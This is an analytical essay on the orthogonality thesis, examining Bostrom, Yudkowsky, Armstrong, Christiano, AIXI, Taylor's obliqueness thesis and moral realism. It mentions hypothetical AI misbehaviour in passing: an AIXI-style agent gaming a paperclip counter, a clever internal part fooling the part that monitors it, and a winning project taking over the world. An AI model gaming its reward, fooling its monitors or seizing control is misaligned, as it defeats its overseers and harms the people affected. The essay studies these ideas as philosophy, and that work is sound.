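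Paul, a participant in the discussion who is apparently Christiano, used a toy model to estimate how much it would matter if the strong form were slightly false. Two projects compete, and the more productive one takes over the world. Their productivity varies at random, typically by a factor of two, so a project whose goals make it 5% less productive still has about a 48% chance of winning. He called a loss of this size regrettable but far from catastrophic. But he warned that people can easily think one approach to AI is 10% as effective as another when it is really 0.0001% as effective.

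All three forms require only one suitable agent among all possible designs. AIXI-tl, a cut-down version of AIXI that a computer could in theory run, can only pursue goals about its own inputs, such as a reward signal, so it would be hard to adapt it to fill the world with diamonds. Yudkowsky does not count this against the thesis, because some other design might be able to do it. His reasoning is fair, but it makes the thesis very difficult to refute by examining any particular machine.

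For practical purposes, Yudkowsky relies on two further claims about the methods available to human developers. The first, which he calls implementation dependence, is that these methods are varied enough to produce both machines that share our values and machines that don't. He regards this claim as the core of the argument that working on giving AI good values is both necessary and possible. The second is that at least one feasible method would let developers choose the machine's goals freely. Both claims are about what developers can build, and someone could accept the weak form while rejecting them both.

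The table sets out the different versions of the thesis, followed by two claims that people sometimes confuse with it.

| Reading | Kind of claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every combination is logically possible | Logical | A contradiction in the idea of a highly intelligent agent with some ordinary goal |
| Ultraweak form: some mind has the goal | Existence claim about all possible minds | A proof that no mind, however feeble, could have some ordinary goal |
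| Weak form: some agent optimises for any tractable goal | Existence claim about the design space | A tractable goal for which there is no such agent |
| Strong form: the agent needs no extra complexity or defect | Existence claim, plus a claim about efficiency | A goal that is harder to pursue for its own sake than for pay |
| Restricted thesis: the agent could exist in our universe | Existence claim that depends on physics | A goal of manageable size that no efficient physical agent could have |
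| Buildable version: high intelligence hardly limits the goals we could build in | Mainly empirical | Large categories of goals that developers could never give a superintelligence |
| The superintelligences people build will probably have bad goals | Forecast | Strong evidence that developers can reliably put in good goals and check them |
| Intelligence and goals are unrelated | Statistical | A clear correlation among the agents in question |

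### From possible to probable

The essay that polled readers about the word "orthogonality" accuses people who worry about AI of switching between these claims. When challenged, they defend the claim that nearly any combination of intelligence and goals is possible, but they draw conclusions as if they had shown that a superintelligence would probably, or almost certainly, have bad goals.

The argument for near-certainty has two premises: we can infer nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence, and human beings could survive only a tiny fraction of the enormous number of possible goals. The conclusion is that a superintelligence will almost certainly have a goal that we couldn't survive.

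This treats building a machine as if it were picking a goal at random. Suppose a house key has five notches, each with ten possible depths. There are 100,000 possible keys, and only one opens your door. A random key would almost certainly fail, but a locksmith who copies your key will usually succeed, because he is aiming at one pattern. Developers also aim at particular goals, and very few would choose one that would get them killed. Their chances depend on how well they can aim and how well they can check the result, so we can't work out those chances by counting goals. They might still be poor, since a locksmith can test a key and cut another, while the makers of a superintelligence might not get a second attempt.

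The essay's evidence that readers make this mistake is thin. Its two polls drew only 29 answers in total, and the wording of the first was ambiguous. Early in the second, someone commented that the statistical reading was clearly false, which could have discouraged others from choosing it. The essay's best guess is that between 20% and 80% of the people in its community who know the thesis misread it as a claim that intelligence and goals are independent, and so few answers could hardly support a narrower range.

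Bostrom himself does not make the mistake of treating goals as random. He says we can sometimes predict a superintelligence's goals by asking who will build it and what they want or, if it is a copy of a human brain, what that human wanted. His claim that simple goals are easier to build in also implies, as the essay points out, that some combinations of intelligence and goals are more likely than others.

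Armstrong's wording is more misleading. In his abstract, he describes the thesis as the idea that goals and intelligence are "independent of each other". The phrase "extremely little constraint" could mean that very few combinations are impossible, or that intelligence hardly affects which goals are likely. However, he also says that developers will probably aim at a narrow target in the space of goals, so he doesn't think of them as picking goals at random. The charge is fairer against some later writers. One paper that compares spending on emergency foods with spending on AI safety cites Bostrom for the claim that an AI's goals are "essentially arbitrary".

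A possibility can still be a reason for caution. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* recommends acting "as if" the thesis is true, because the philosophical objections to it are uncertain and the stakes are high. People insure their houses without believing that they will probably burn down. But how much caution is reasonable depends on how likely the harm is, and the thesis does not include an estimate of that.

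### When possibility is enough

Defenders reply that they only need to show that an intelligent agent with bad goals is possible, because they are arguing against people who think that intelligence guarantees good goals. Similarly, we can refute the claim that ravens have to be black by showing that a white raven is possible, but we would have to find a white raven to refute the claim that all ravens are in fact black.

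Some people hold the first kind of view about AI. Armstrong cites András Kornai, who starts from a philosophical argument that all agents must respect one another's rights to freedom and well-being. Yudkowsky describes the view that even an AI designed to maximise paperclips would reflect on its goal, reject it as stupid and come to value all sapient life. This view is false if a paperclip maximiser could keep its goal after reflecting on it, whether or not anyone ever builds one.

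The reply does not work against someone who expects developers to do a good job, or against *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026. The essay accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is a possible mind, but denies that such goals are a plausible outcome once real systems are trained, modify themselves and compete. It complains that the paperclip example, besides illustrating that intelligence doesn't guarantee human values, encourages readers to assume that a stupid goal would survive a great deal of reflection.

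In the comments, defenders answered that even the strong form concerns what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could design from scratch. They said that some goals are obviously more likely than others to emerge from competition. They seem to read Yudkowsky correctly, but on that reading the thesis does not answer the essay, which is about competition.

A comment under *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* goes further and calls the thesis obviously true in principle but obviously false in practice, because some combinations of intelligence and goals are much easier for humans to build. If the practical version means that all combinations are equally easy to build, Bostrom would agree that it is false. The buildable version in the table is a different claim, since one combination can be much harder to build than another and still be buildable.

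### The thesis as a premise

Philosophers differ in how much they try to conclude from the thesis. Müller and Cannon (2022) set out what they call the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity. Its only two premises are that AI may become superintelligent, at which point we lose control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Because these premises concern only what may happen and what can exist, we can conclude at most that a catastrophe is possible, and we would need other grounds to estimate its probability.

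In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung asks whether a superintelligence must be moral, and the mere possibility of one that isn't would answer that question. He also gives tentative reasons to think that the orthogonality thesis would hold for a superintelligence that people actually create, so he treats this as a claim that needs its own argument.

More recent work tends to give the thesis a smaller role. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney asks whether AI agents would seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. If they would, developers would need to train this tendency out of them. Tarsney uses the thesis only to say that high intelligence "doesn't guarantee" any particular final goal, such as human welfare or a dislike of power. His argument has a separate premise that it is hard to give an AI the right values, and he says it is unclear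 whether this premise is true.

Tarsney does assign probabilities to goals, but he states the assumptions behind them. To make sense of the idea that power is useful for most goals, he imagines choosing an agent's utility function at random. Two of his three conditions matter here. He rules out no utility function in advance, and swapping the utilities of two outcomes never changes an assignment's probability. Suppose one door leads only to outcome A, and a second lets the agent choose between B and C. Ignoring ties, each outcome has a one in three chance of being the agent's favourite, so the agent has a two in three chance of choosing the second door.

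The condition that nothing is ruled out resembles the orthogonality thesis, but to get the two thirds we also need the condition about swapping, which represents our ignorance of what the agent wants. If we learned that developers had successfully trained the agent to prefer A, we should expect it to take the first door.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) also focuses on the claim that agents with very different goals will seek power, rather than on the orthogonality thesis. It argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of this claim, and that none of the leading defences establishes a strong enough version. Someone could accept both this criticism and the orthogonality thesis.

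By contrast, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* still treats the thesis as a very strong assumption. It first describes the thesis as an "absolute separation" between intelligence and values, and then gives the modest version, that an intelligent agent could in theory pursue any goal. It compares the separation to classical decision theory, which represents what an agent knows and what it wants with independent variables. The two versions differ because Bostrom's thesis does not require knowledge and values to be separate in every agent, or even in most. A highly intelligent machine that wanted paperclips would be an example of what he had in mind even if its knowledge and values were inseparable.

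## Do idealised agents show that any goal can be combined with high intelligence?

The most direct way to show that an agent with a strange goal is possible is to specify one. We can do this for almost any goal if we ignore how much computation the agent would need.

### Picking the best policy

The twitching robot had 16,384 possible policies for responding to its light. Any machine with finitely many actions, observations and steps also has finitely many policies, so at least one policy must have the highest expected score, however we score the machine's possible histories.

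We can write this as a formula. For any utility function U over histories, the best policy is

π* = argmax_π Σ_h P(h | π) U(h).

Here P(h | π) is the probability of history h if the machine follows policy π, and "argmax" means the π that makes the sum largest.

U sets the machine's goal, and we can choose any U. If U counts paperclips, π* is the policy that makes the most paperclips on average, and if U counts happy people, π* produces the largest number of them on average. The machine's predictions come from P, which is the same in both cases, so changing the goal doesn't make them any worse.

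Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives a version of this argument for an agent that maximises its total reward. He says that finding the best policy so easily is unremarkable, because assuming a completely known environment "trivialized everything". The formula above allows for chance, but the machine is still given the correct probabilities, which an intelligent agent would have to work out.

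### How AIXI works

AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, starts without knowing what kind of world it is in. It considers every program that could be producing its observations and weights them as Legg and Hutter's measure does, halving the weight for each extra bit of program length. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains that AIXI learns by eliminating programs that contradict what it has observed. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward according to the remaining programs, taking into account what it might learn later.

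Suppose AIXI finds a lever and considers only two programs. In a 10-bit program, the lever always pays £1. In a 12-bit program, it pays £1 three times and then stops. (Real programs would be longer, and there would be infinitely many of them.) The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 80%. Three payments fit both programs, so they don't change the probabilities. The expected payment from the fourth pull is therefore 80p, and AIXI will prefer it to a button that reliably pays 50p. If the fourth pull pays nothing, AIXI rules out the shorter program and switches to the button.

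Armstrong calls AIXI the best reward maximiser there is in theory. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says more precisely that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with AIXI's weights, but that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. If the lever really stops after three payments, an agent that always pulls it three times and then uses the button will beat AIXI, which wastes a pull. This doesn't matter much for the orthogonality thesis, which requires high intelligence but not the best result in every environment.

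Like other agents that learn by weighing hypotheses, AIXI typically does well only if the true environment is among its hypotheses. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) calls this a rather weak assumption, since AIXI has so many hypotheses. However, the assumption would fail in a world that contained AIXI itself, because none of the programs it uses as hypotheses could simulate such a world. We should therefore picture AIXI as standing outside the world and exchanging messages with it.

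No computer could run AIXI. Some programs run for ever without producing the next observation, and no general method can identify all of them, so no computer can calculate AIXI's weights exactly. At best, a computer could produce a series of guesses about AIXI's next action that eventually settled on the right one, but we could never be sure that they had settled. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes AIXI as "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm".

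Hutter's cut-down version, AIXI-tl, considers only programs of up to l bits that take up to t steps. He shows that it still outperforms any other agent with the same limits. Its computing time is of the order of t × 2^l. If l were 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, 2^l would be about 1.3 × 10^30. Even with t at 1, a computer that performed 10^18 steps a second would then need about 40,000 years.

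### Wanting rewards and wanting paperclips

AIXI's reward arrives as part of its input. Armstrong points out that we can pair any measurable goal with a reward. For example, we could put a counter at the end of a paperclip production line and send AIXI a reward of 1 for each clip. AIXI will make clips as long as that is the only way to raise the count. But it is maximising the reward, so it would just as readily have the same clip counted a million times if it could. It would therefore be a highly intelligent agent with a goal about its own inputs rather than a paperclip maximiser.

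Wyeth and Hutter (2025) partly fix this in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They replace the total reward with any continuous utility function over the agent's history of actions and observations, and prove that an optimal policy still exists. "Continuous" means roughly that events in the very distant future can change the utility only very slightly.

Without such a condition, an agent with an endless life might have no best policy. Suppose it can claim a prize once, and the prize is worth 1 − 1/t on day t, which is 0.5 on day 2 and 0.99 on day 100. Waiting another day is always better, but an agent that waits for ever gets nothing. This is hardly a serious exception to the thesis, because an agent that claims the prize on day 1,000 gets 0.999, which is close enough to the limit of 1 for any practical purpose.

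Wyeth and Hutter's agents still rank only histories of actions and observations. Two worlds that give an agent the same history get the same utility, even if one contains a billion paperclips and the other contains a convincing video of them. To rank the worlds themselves, U would have to depend on the number of paperclips in each of AIXI's hypotheses. But these hypotheses are arbitrary programs, in which nothing need be labelled "paperclip". AIXI therefore suits goals about its inputs better than goals about the world.

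Armstrong's other idealised agent avoids the difficulty. He imagines a supercomputer outside the universe that uses the laws of physics to compute the future and advises an obedient agent inside the universe. Because the supercomputer predicts the world directly, it can count real paperclips, as long as someone has specified which arrangements of matter are paperclips. In a footnote, Armstrong sets aside the problem of defining a paperclip. This seems fair for an existence argument, since any reasonably exact definition would give us an agent whose final goal humans would find pointless.

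### Armstrong's impossible designer

These agents are either impossible or would need an absurd amount of computing power, so Armstrong tries to show that a real machine could have the same goals. He imagines an AIXI-like super-agent with some goal G. Its task is to design and train a machine that could exist in our world and would accomplish G, and it would design the most effective one possible. If the super-agent succeeds in the thought experiment, then a real machine with that goal could exist.

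Armstrong then lists what people have to believe if they deny the thesis. For some goal G of manageable size, they must hold that:

- no efficient algorithm in the real world could have G;
- a being with G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one;
- a highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years and enormous resources;
- a well-resourced human society that was highly motivated to achieve G could not achieve it, and neither could any alien society;
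- no pattern of reinforcement learning could train an efficient intelligence to follow G, and no evolutionary pressure could produce one.

He thinks these are "extraordinarily strong claims", and they do sound strong. But he also says that they all derive from the first, and if so, the rest of the list adds no new evidence. True claims can also have consequences that sound extraordinary. For example, because there is no largest prime number, an unlimited being could not find one, and a human society would fail after a million years of trying.

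The designer argument has a similar weakness. Some machine must be the best available for achieving G, but it might still be bad at it, and it might not have G as its final goal. Suppose a machine whose final goal was electricity, and which received electricity in return for paperclips, made more paperclips than any machine whose final goal was paperclips. A designer who wanted as many paperclips as possible would build the machine whose final goal was electricity.

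Armstrong says that the claim about human societies runs counter to everything we know about human nature. He is probably right, but someone can deny the thesis without accepting that claim. In a footnote, Armstrong allows the motivation to be a threat that a powerful being will destroy everyone if they fail. People who make paperclips under such a threat have survival as their final goal, so their success would not show that an agent could want paperclips for their own sake.

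Elsewhere in the paper, Armstrong answers this by putting the threat inside the machine. One part of the machine is clever and has survival as its overriding goal. Another part, which can be quite stupid, measures progress towards G and erases the clever part if there is too little. The machine as a whole then pursues G. Armstrong adds that if the clever part were at all like a human being, it would soon make G its own goal. Until then, the arrangement works only if the clever part cannot fool the stupid one, and the paperclip counter had the same problem.

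### Making paperclips for pay

Yudkowsky's example of aliens who pay for paperclips provides a better argument. The paid workers would need to know how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and how to find a policy that would produce many. These are factual questions, and their answers do not depend on why anyone is asking. A machine that answered them as well as the workers and then carried out the best policy it found would make as many paperclips as they did, without needing wages or needing to believe that paperclips are good.

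This is a more persuasive argument than the designer one because we already know that the paid workers could exist. It also deals with the worry that a paperclip maximiser would be too narrow-minded to do science. If studying electromagnetism leads to better paperclip factories, a maximiser that knows this will study it. Anyone who predicts otherwise is assuming that the maximiser knows less about making paperclips than they do.

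In the discussion under Yudkowsky's article, Geraschenko objected that the argument seems to be about how hard it is to achieve different goals, not how hard it is to hold them. This is a good objection. If the paid workers drift into making staples, they notice because the money stops. A maximiser that drifted into wanting staples would have no other desire that led it to correct the change. Perhaps it could easily prevent this drift, and perhaps the workers would need just as many safeguards against losing interest in money. But we can't find out by considering only how people would make paperclips for pay.

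### From unlimited agents to efficient ones

The formula for π* assumes unlimited computing power, so the machine can work out every probability before using U. A real machine has limited computing power and must choose which experiments to run and which questions to spend time on. Those choices depend partly on its goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* makes this point about living things, whose learning serves their needs.

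Yudkowsky recognises that an efficient agent must set priorities, but he replies that very different goals often call for the same knowledge. A paperclip maximiser and a philanthropist would both want to understand energy, materials and other people's plans. The philanthropist would presumably know more about malaria and less about wire, but neither would have to be less intelligent.

With unlimited computing, a program could play perfect chess by exhaustive search of every possible game. With one small change, it could also play perfect "losing chess", in which you win by getting rid of all your pieces. But a fast chess program with limited computing relies on shortcuts, such as the rule that a queen is worth more than a bishop, and many of these are useless or harmful in losing chess. A fast program for losing chess might need more or less computing time than one for ordinary chess, and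 we could not tell which from the exhaustive search.

This does not refute the strong form of the thesis, which allows some goals to be harder to achieve than others. People paid to play losing chess would face the same difficulty. But it shows that two goals can be equally easy for an unlimited agent even when one takes an efficient agent more resources than the other. The same might be true of making paperclips for their own sake and making them for money.

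Yudkowsky thinks the burden of proof lies with the critic. We have formulas for agents with unlimited computing power and any goal, and he knows of no reason why agents that maximise worthwhile happiness should have practical versions while paperclip maximisers don't. He reports that, as of early 2017, the latest work on agents that can reason about their own successors needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the propositions they considered. If we take that to mean 2^(2^n) steps, a size of 5 requires about four billion steps, and a size of 10 requires a number of steps with 309 digits. A critic who expects every AI to value all sapient life has to claim that researchers could make such designs practical for that goal but not for paperclips.

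That would be a surprising claim, but a critic could make the more modest claim that some goals would require 10% more resources than others, or ten times more. A design that takes 10^308 steps provides no evidence about differences of that size.

### Christiano's doubts about efficiency

In the same discussion, a participant named Paul, who may be Paul Christiano, said that the only robust argument for the thesis is that unbounded agents can probably have any goal. He thought even this was "a bit dicey" and noted that it "doesn't speak to efficiency". He then suggested several ways in which a goal might reduce an agent's efficiency.

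A powerful agent might contain many internal processes, some of which might be good at getting copied or gaining influence over the rest. The agent would have to keep suppressing these processes to stay devoted to paperclips. An agent that wanted to reproduce and expand its influence could let them spread and avoid that effort. Christiano wasn't sure of this, since any agent might need the same discipline to act competently.

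Some useful algorithms might also be naturally suited to optimising what an agent senses. Redirecting them towards the outside world could then use up a constant fraction of the agent's resources. The paperclip maximiser would have to redirect them, but an agent that only wanted a high reading on the paperclip counter would not.

He also suggests that a goal might have to affect behaviour at every level. Christiano doubts that all of a machine's reasoning could be general-purpose, as it is in the usual picture, where a small part of the machine holds the goal and a vast amount of reasoning serves it. If only one part in a billion of the machine's memory and internal communication concerns its goal, the goal cannot guide the small details of what the machine does. A complicated goal might need more room. The machine could save space by storing a pointer, such as "I want whatever is written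 in the envelope over there", but some inefficiency remains if even the pointer takes more room than the simplest goals.

None of these suggestions comes with evidence, as Christiano acknowledged. He thought it more important that "we really don't know what's going on here", and said he would not be especially confident in the thesis even if he had no counterexamples in mind. This seems a good reason to doubt Yudkowsky's 99% confidence, but a weak reason to think the thesis false.

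Whether such losses would refute the thesis depends on how we state it. Yudkowsky's standard of 95% efficiency allows a constant loss of 3% but not one of 40%. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, on which the maximiser's relative efficiency must approach 100% as agents become more sophisticated, so even a constant loss of 3% would make the thesis false. An overhead of fixed size, such as a million bits to store the goal, would be harmless, because it becomes negligible as machines grow.

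### How much would a 5% handicap matter?

In Christiano's toy model of two competing projects, the project with a 5% handicap had about a 48% chance of winning. The calculation treats each project's productivity as log-normal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. The typical spread is a factor of two, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

The handicap lowers the weaker project's average log-productivity by 0.0513, because ln 0.95 ≈ −0.0513. If luck affects the two projects independently, the difference between their log-productivities has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.693 ≈ 0.980. The handicap is therefore 0.0513 / 0.980 ≈ 0.052 standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, the weaker project has a 47.9% chance of being ahead, compared with 50% without the handicap.

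The same calculation gives very different results for other assumptions:

| Productivity compared with the rival | Typical spread | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Factor of 2 | 47.9% |
| 95% | Factor of 1.1 | 35% |
| 50% | Factor of 2 | 24% |
| 10% | Factor of 2 | 0.9% |

Christiano mentions that the handicap would matter more if there were more competitors or if luck averaged out over time. For instance, if the contest consisted of a hundred independent rounds and the gains multiplied together, the project with the 5% handicap would have about a 30% chance of winning.

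The 5% handicap is an assumption, so the model doesn't measure how much a particular goal would handicap a machine. It suggests that the strong form could be slightly false without much practical effect, at least where luck plays a large part. If the true handicap were 90%, machines with that goal could be possible and still almost never win.

### The obliqueness thesis

All these estimates assume that we can distinguish an agent's goal from its knowledge. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor (2024) doubts that the two can generally be separated. She rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and the opposite view, that all agents arrive at the same goal as they become more intelligent. On her view, greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents agree.

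One of her arguments is that different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same choices. Suppose a courier thinks there is a 50% chance of a flood. Taking the boat has a utility of 8 if there is a flood and 0 if there isn't, while taking the van has a utility of 2 if there is a flood and 5 if there isn't. The expected utilities are 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4 for the boat and 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 for the van, so the courier takes the boat. A second courier thinks there is an 80% chance of a flood but cares only a quarter as much about what happens in one. For this courier, the boat has an expected utility of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and the van has 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.4. Both numbers are the first courier's divided by 2.5, and the same would be true for any other vehicle, so the two couriers will always make the same choices. We therefore cannot tell from their behaviour which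 of them thinks a flood is more likely and which cares more about what happens in one.

Taylor infers that if intelligence constrains beliefs, it probably constrains values too. She finds that Yudkowsky's story about the aliens also replaces a strange desire for paperclips with a strange belief about who will pay for them. More intelligent people would revise their beliefs about what the aliens would reward, and so act differently.

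The inference seems too quick. The couriers show that behaviour alone does not determine an agent's goal, but the orthogonality thesis needs only one suitable agent for each goal. If we build a machine with separate parts for predicting floods and for scoring outcomes, we can examine those parts as well as its behaviour. Taylor considers the courier argument weaker than another of hers, that agents' beliefs and preferences tend to get closer to fully consistent as the agents become more intelligent.

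A better argument starts from the limits on real reasoning. A real agent has to work out the mathematical consequences of its beliefs, whereas an ideal agent knows them all at once. Taylor models this with logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Programs bet against each other on the statements, and a theorem prover settles the bets. Logical induction is computable, unlike AIXI, but far too slow for practical use.

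Proof alone can never settle some of the statements, so no proof could force the agent to change its mind about them. Keeping the agent's values among these statements would not reliably keep the values fixed, because it is hard to know in advance which statements these are, and their probabilities still shift as the method makes them consistent with others. If one of the symbols stood for utility, the agent's views about which outcomes had high utility would shift as well. So the agent would have no clearly marked part that held its values and stayed the same while it thought.

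A defender could reply that changing an estimate is not the same as changing a goal. When a paperclip machine calculates that a second factory would double its output, it assigns the factory a higher utility, but it still wants paperclips. Taylor's examples are harder to classify. Some people think they would survive only if their bodies kept the same atoms, then drop this view when someone argues that it distinguishes between identical arrangements of matter. They may have corrected a mistake about survival, or they may now care about something else. Taylor thinks that more intelligent agents notice more of these symmetries and adjust their values to fit. She says that people who have thought longer about such questions accept the arguments more often, but she gives no figures, and people who choose to spend years on them may be unusual to begin with.

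She also argues that simple attempts to separate beliefs from values tend to fail when a system has enough computing power, because some internal process with different values takes over. This resembles Christiano's worry about processes that spread themselves. Human brains also do not appear to have a separate component for values that reflection and language do not affect, though Taylor admits that this does not rule out a superintelligence having one.

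The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that getting an AI's values right would matter as much as ever if superintelligences could still end up with different values, only some of which we would accept. Taylor answered that we would have less influence than before, because we could pass on only a translation of our values. Dai also thought that current failures to translate values into a new picture of the world were very weak evidence that nobody could do it. Taylor does not claim to have a proof. Her rough guess is that the angle between intelligence and values is only three degrees, rather than the ninety that orthogonality would imply, but she says it is unclear what question this answers.

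Even if she is right about how agents tend to develop, an unusual agent with separate beliefs and values could still exist. Obliqueness would refute the strong form only if every efficient agent had to mix beliefs and values in a way that made some goals harder to hold. Logical induction is only one model of limited reasoning, so it does not show that every efficient agent must do this.

### What the existence argument proves

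The formula for π* proves that for any utility function over a finite set of histories, some policy is optimal. AIXI and its extensions show that an idealised agent can also learn about its world and plan for a wide range of goals. This refutes the claim that high intelligence, in Bostrom's sense, is logically compatible with only a few good goals. It also supports the weak form of the thesis if the design space includes agents with unlimited computing power.

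The formula does not prove Armstrong's restricted thesis, which requires an efficient machine that could exist in our universe, or the strong form, which requires the goal to add no difficulty. Whether either thesis is true is partly a mathematical question, because it depends on which algorithms are possible, but nobody has proved an answer. The formula also does not show which goals developers could build into a machine. To learn that, we would have to study the methods they could use and the results of using them.

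## Could greater intelligence rule out a goal?

Critics of the thesis often doubt that a machine intelligent enough to cover the Earth in paperclip factories could fail to realize that paperclips are not worth making. Defenders reply that no increase in an agent's skill at prediction and planning removes a final goal by itself.

Suppose the paperclip machine with its tonne of steel, whose best plan had an expected utility of 9, becomes more intelligent. It discovers that it could rent a press with a 95% chance of turning all the steel into paperclips and a 5% chance of stopping halfway. This plan has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 5 = 9.75, so the machine switches to it. Better planning gave it another option and better prediction gave it the probabilities, but neither changed the utility it assigned to each outcome.

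The words "by itself" are needed because training that makes a machine more intelligent may also change its goals, and a machine might give up a goal as part of a bargain. The reply is harder to apply to minds like those Taylor describes, where nothing clearly separates what the agent wants from what it believes.

### Is and ought

Hume noticed that writers on morality move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, without explaining the step. For example, "It is sunny" does not imply "I ought to go outside" unless we add a premise like "it is good to get some sun". This point is separate from his view that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone.

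Yudkowsky argues that a paperclip maximiser never has to take this step. Like the workers the aliens pay, it only has to work out which plan would produce the most paperclips, a question of fact it can answer without deciding whether paperclips are worth making. Similarly, an accountant can tell which of two schemes avoids more tax without judging whether anyone should avoid tax.

The argument requires a weaker claim than Hume's. It would still work even if we could derive an "ought" from an "is", as long as we could also settle questions of fact without settling questions of worth. Armstrong also regards the thesis as related to Hume's but narrower, since "intelligence" and "final goals" carry less moral weight than "reason" and "morality".

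We can picture a paperclip-maximising machine in two ways. In the first, "makes more paperclips" plays the role for the machine that "is better" plays for us, which raises the question of why such a clever machine can't see that our standard is better justified than its own. Yudkowsky thinks a second picture is deeper, in which the machine considers only questions of fact and has no view about what is better. It turns someone into paperclips without ever considering the value of human life, so it isn't disagreeing with us about that value. Its behaviour shows us that people contain useful atoms, but nothing about what is right. Someone can therefore believe both that the machine is possible and that what it does is objectively wrong.

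This seems correct, because working out how to make paperclips doesn't involve judging their worth. But an efficient mind might need other interests to learn enough about the world, and we can't determine from Hume's distinction whether it would.

### Pain on future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he doesn't care about pain on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. But when he plans ahead, he always prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day, even though he knows that "Tuesday" is only a name on the calendar.

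Parfit considered this man irrational, but he need not be stupid. Suppose he has to have a tooth out, and the choice is between Tuesday without an anaesthetic and Wednesday with one. He prefers Tuesday, so he has to persuade a dentist to do it. He also has to foresee that he will want to run away when the day arrives, and perhaps pay in advance. He could be brilliant at the prediction and planning this takes.

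Bostrom takes no position on whether the man is irrational. His argument requires only that the man is "not necessarily unintelligent", because the thesis concerns intelligence as skill at reaching goals. He treats morality the same way. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them must act on them, a machine might be superb at reaching its goals but lack some other faculty that full understanding requires.

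The Tuesday example shows that "irrational" and "unintelligent" mean different things, but it cannot show whether the abilities involved always occur together, which is a question about minds. If they did, so that a mind without the moral faculty also planned badly, it would be fair to suspect Bostrom of protecting his thesis by moving every ability that threatens it out of "intelligence" and into "rationality".

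### The moral realist's case

If moral realists are right that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone thinks, a superintelligence could presumably discover what is worth pursuing. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is a "decent chance" that humans and machines will agree about them.

The best argument for this view is the comparison with mathematics. A machine able to take over the world would have to know calculus, which nobody learns just by observing physical objects. If general reasoning can teach a mind such abstract subjects, it would be strange for it to fail at ethics in particular. Human history also gives this view some support. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet those descendants have used reason to question their own instincts and to conclude that slavery is wrong.

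But discovering what is good is not the same as pursuing it. The mathematician Olle Häggström examined moral realism as one of four challenges to Bostrom's account of machine motivation in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019). Dung sets out the resulting argument, which has three premises:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. A superintelligence would know them.
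3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it.

The third premise is a form of moral internalism. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower. The argument therefore combines two disputed views, though a poll can't settle whether they are right.

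The comparison with mathematics makes the second premise look more secure than it is. An engineer who keeps getting the mathematics wrong will eventually have a bridge collapse, but a paperclip machine that gets ethics wrong may never see a prediction fail, because its factories work equally well either way. It could still discover moral truths by reflection alone, as mathematicians discover theorems, but it would have less pressure to do so.

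The third premise is the crucial one. Many internalists think moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Others think stronger desires can outweigh the motivation. Dung grants his opponents the strong version, in which the motivation is always present, and argues that even this doesn't help them.

A professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers and give her friends sound ethical advice, yet be completely unmoved by any of it. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist. They say that when she calls lying wrong, she isn't making a genuine moral judgement, perhaps because she uses the word without really meaning it. They would have to say the same about a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, which Dung says "is not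 comforting."

So the realist has to choose what "knowing" a moral truth involves. If it involves caring, then a superintelligence could be skilled at prediction and planning without knowing any moral truths, and the second premise is doubtful. If an accurate theoretical grasp is enough, then the professor knows moral truths but doesn't care about them, and the third premise is false.

A realist might do better to drop the definitions and make the empirical claim that any mind that understands suffering well enough will come to care about it. A little evidence points in this direction. The philosopher Peter Railton points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths, and suggests that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. If so, removing a machine's moral sense might seriously damage the rest of its intelligence. But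 psychopaths' abilities developed together in a human brain, so the evidence may not apply to machines. As Dung notes, Railton doesn't claim that this is the only way to build a superintelligence. His suggestion is about what developers are likely to produce, and it doesn't show that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is impossible.

(Nor would a moral superintelligence necessarily be good news for us. *Against Coercion* expects a machine that was a genuine moral agent to follow objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to. If the correct morality told it to create as much pleasure as possible, it might conclude that human brains were an inefficient use of the material.)

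### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, challenge the argument about AI risk without assuming moral realism. They accept both of its premises, the one about losing control of a superintelligence and the orthogonality thesis. But they argue that the premises are true in different senses of "intelligence", so the conclusion doesn't follow.

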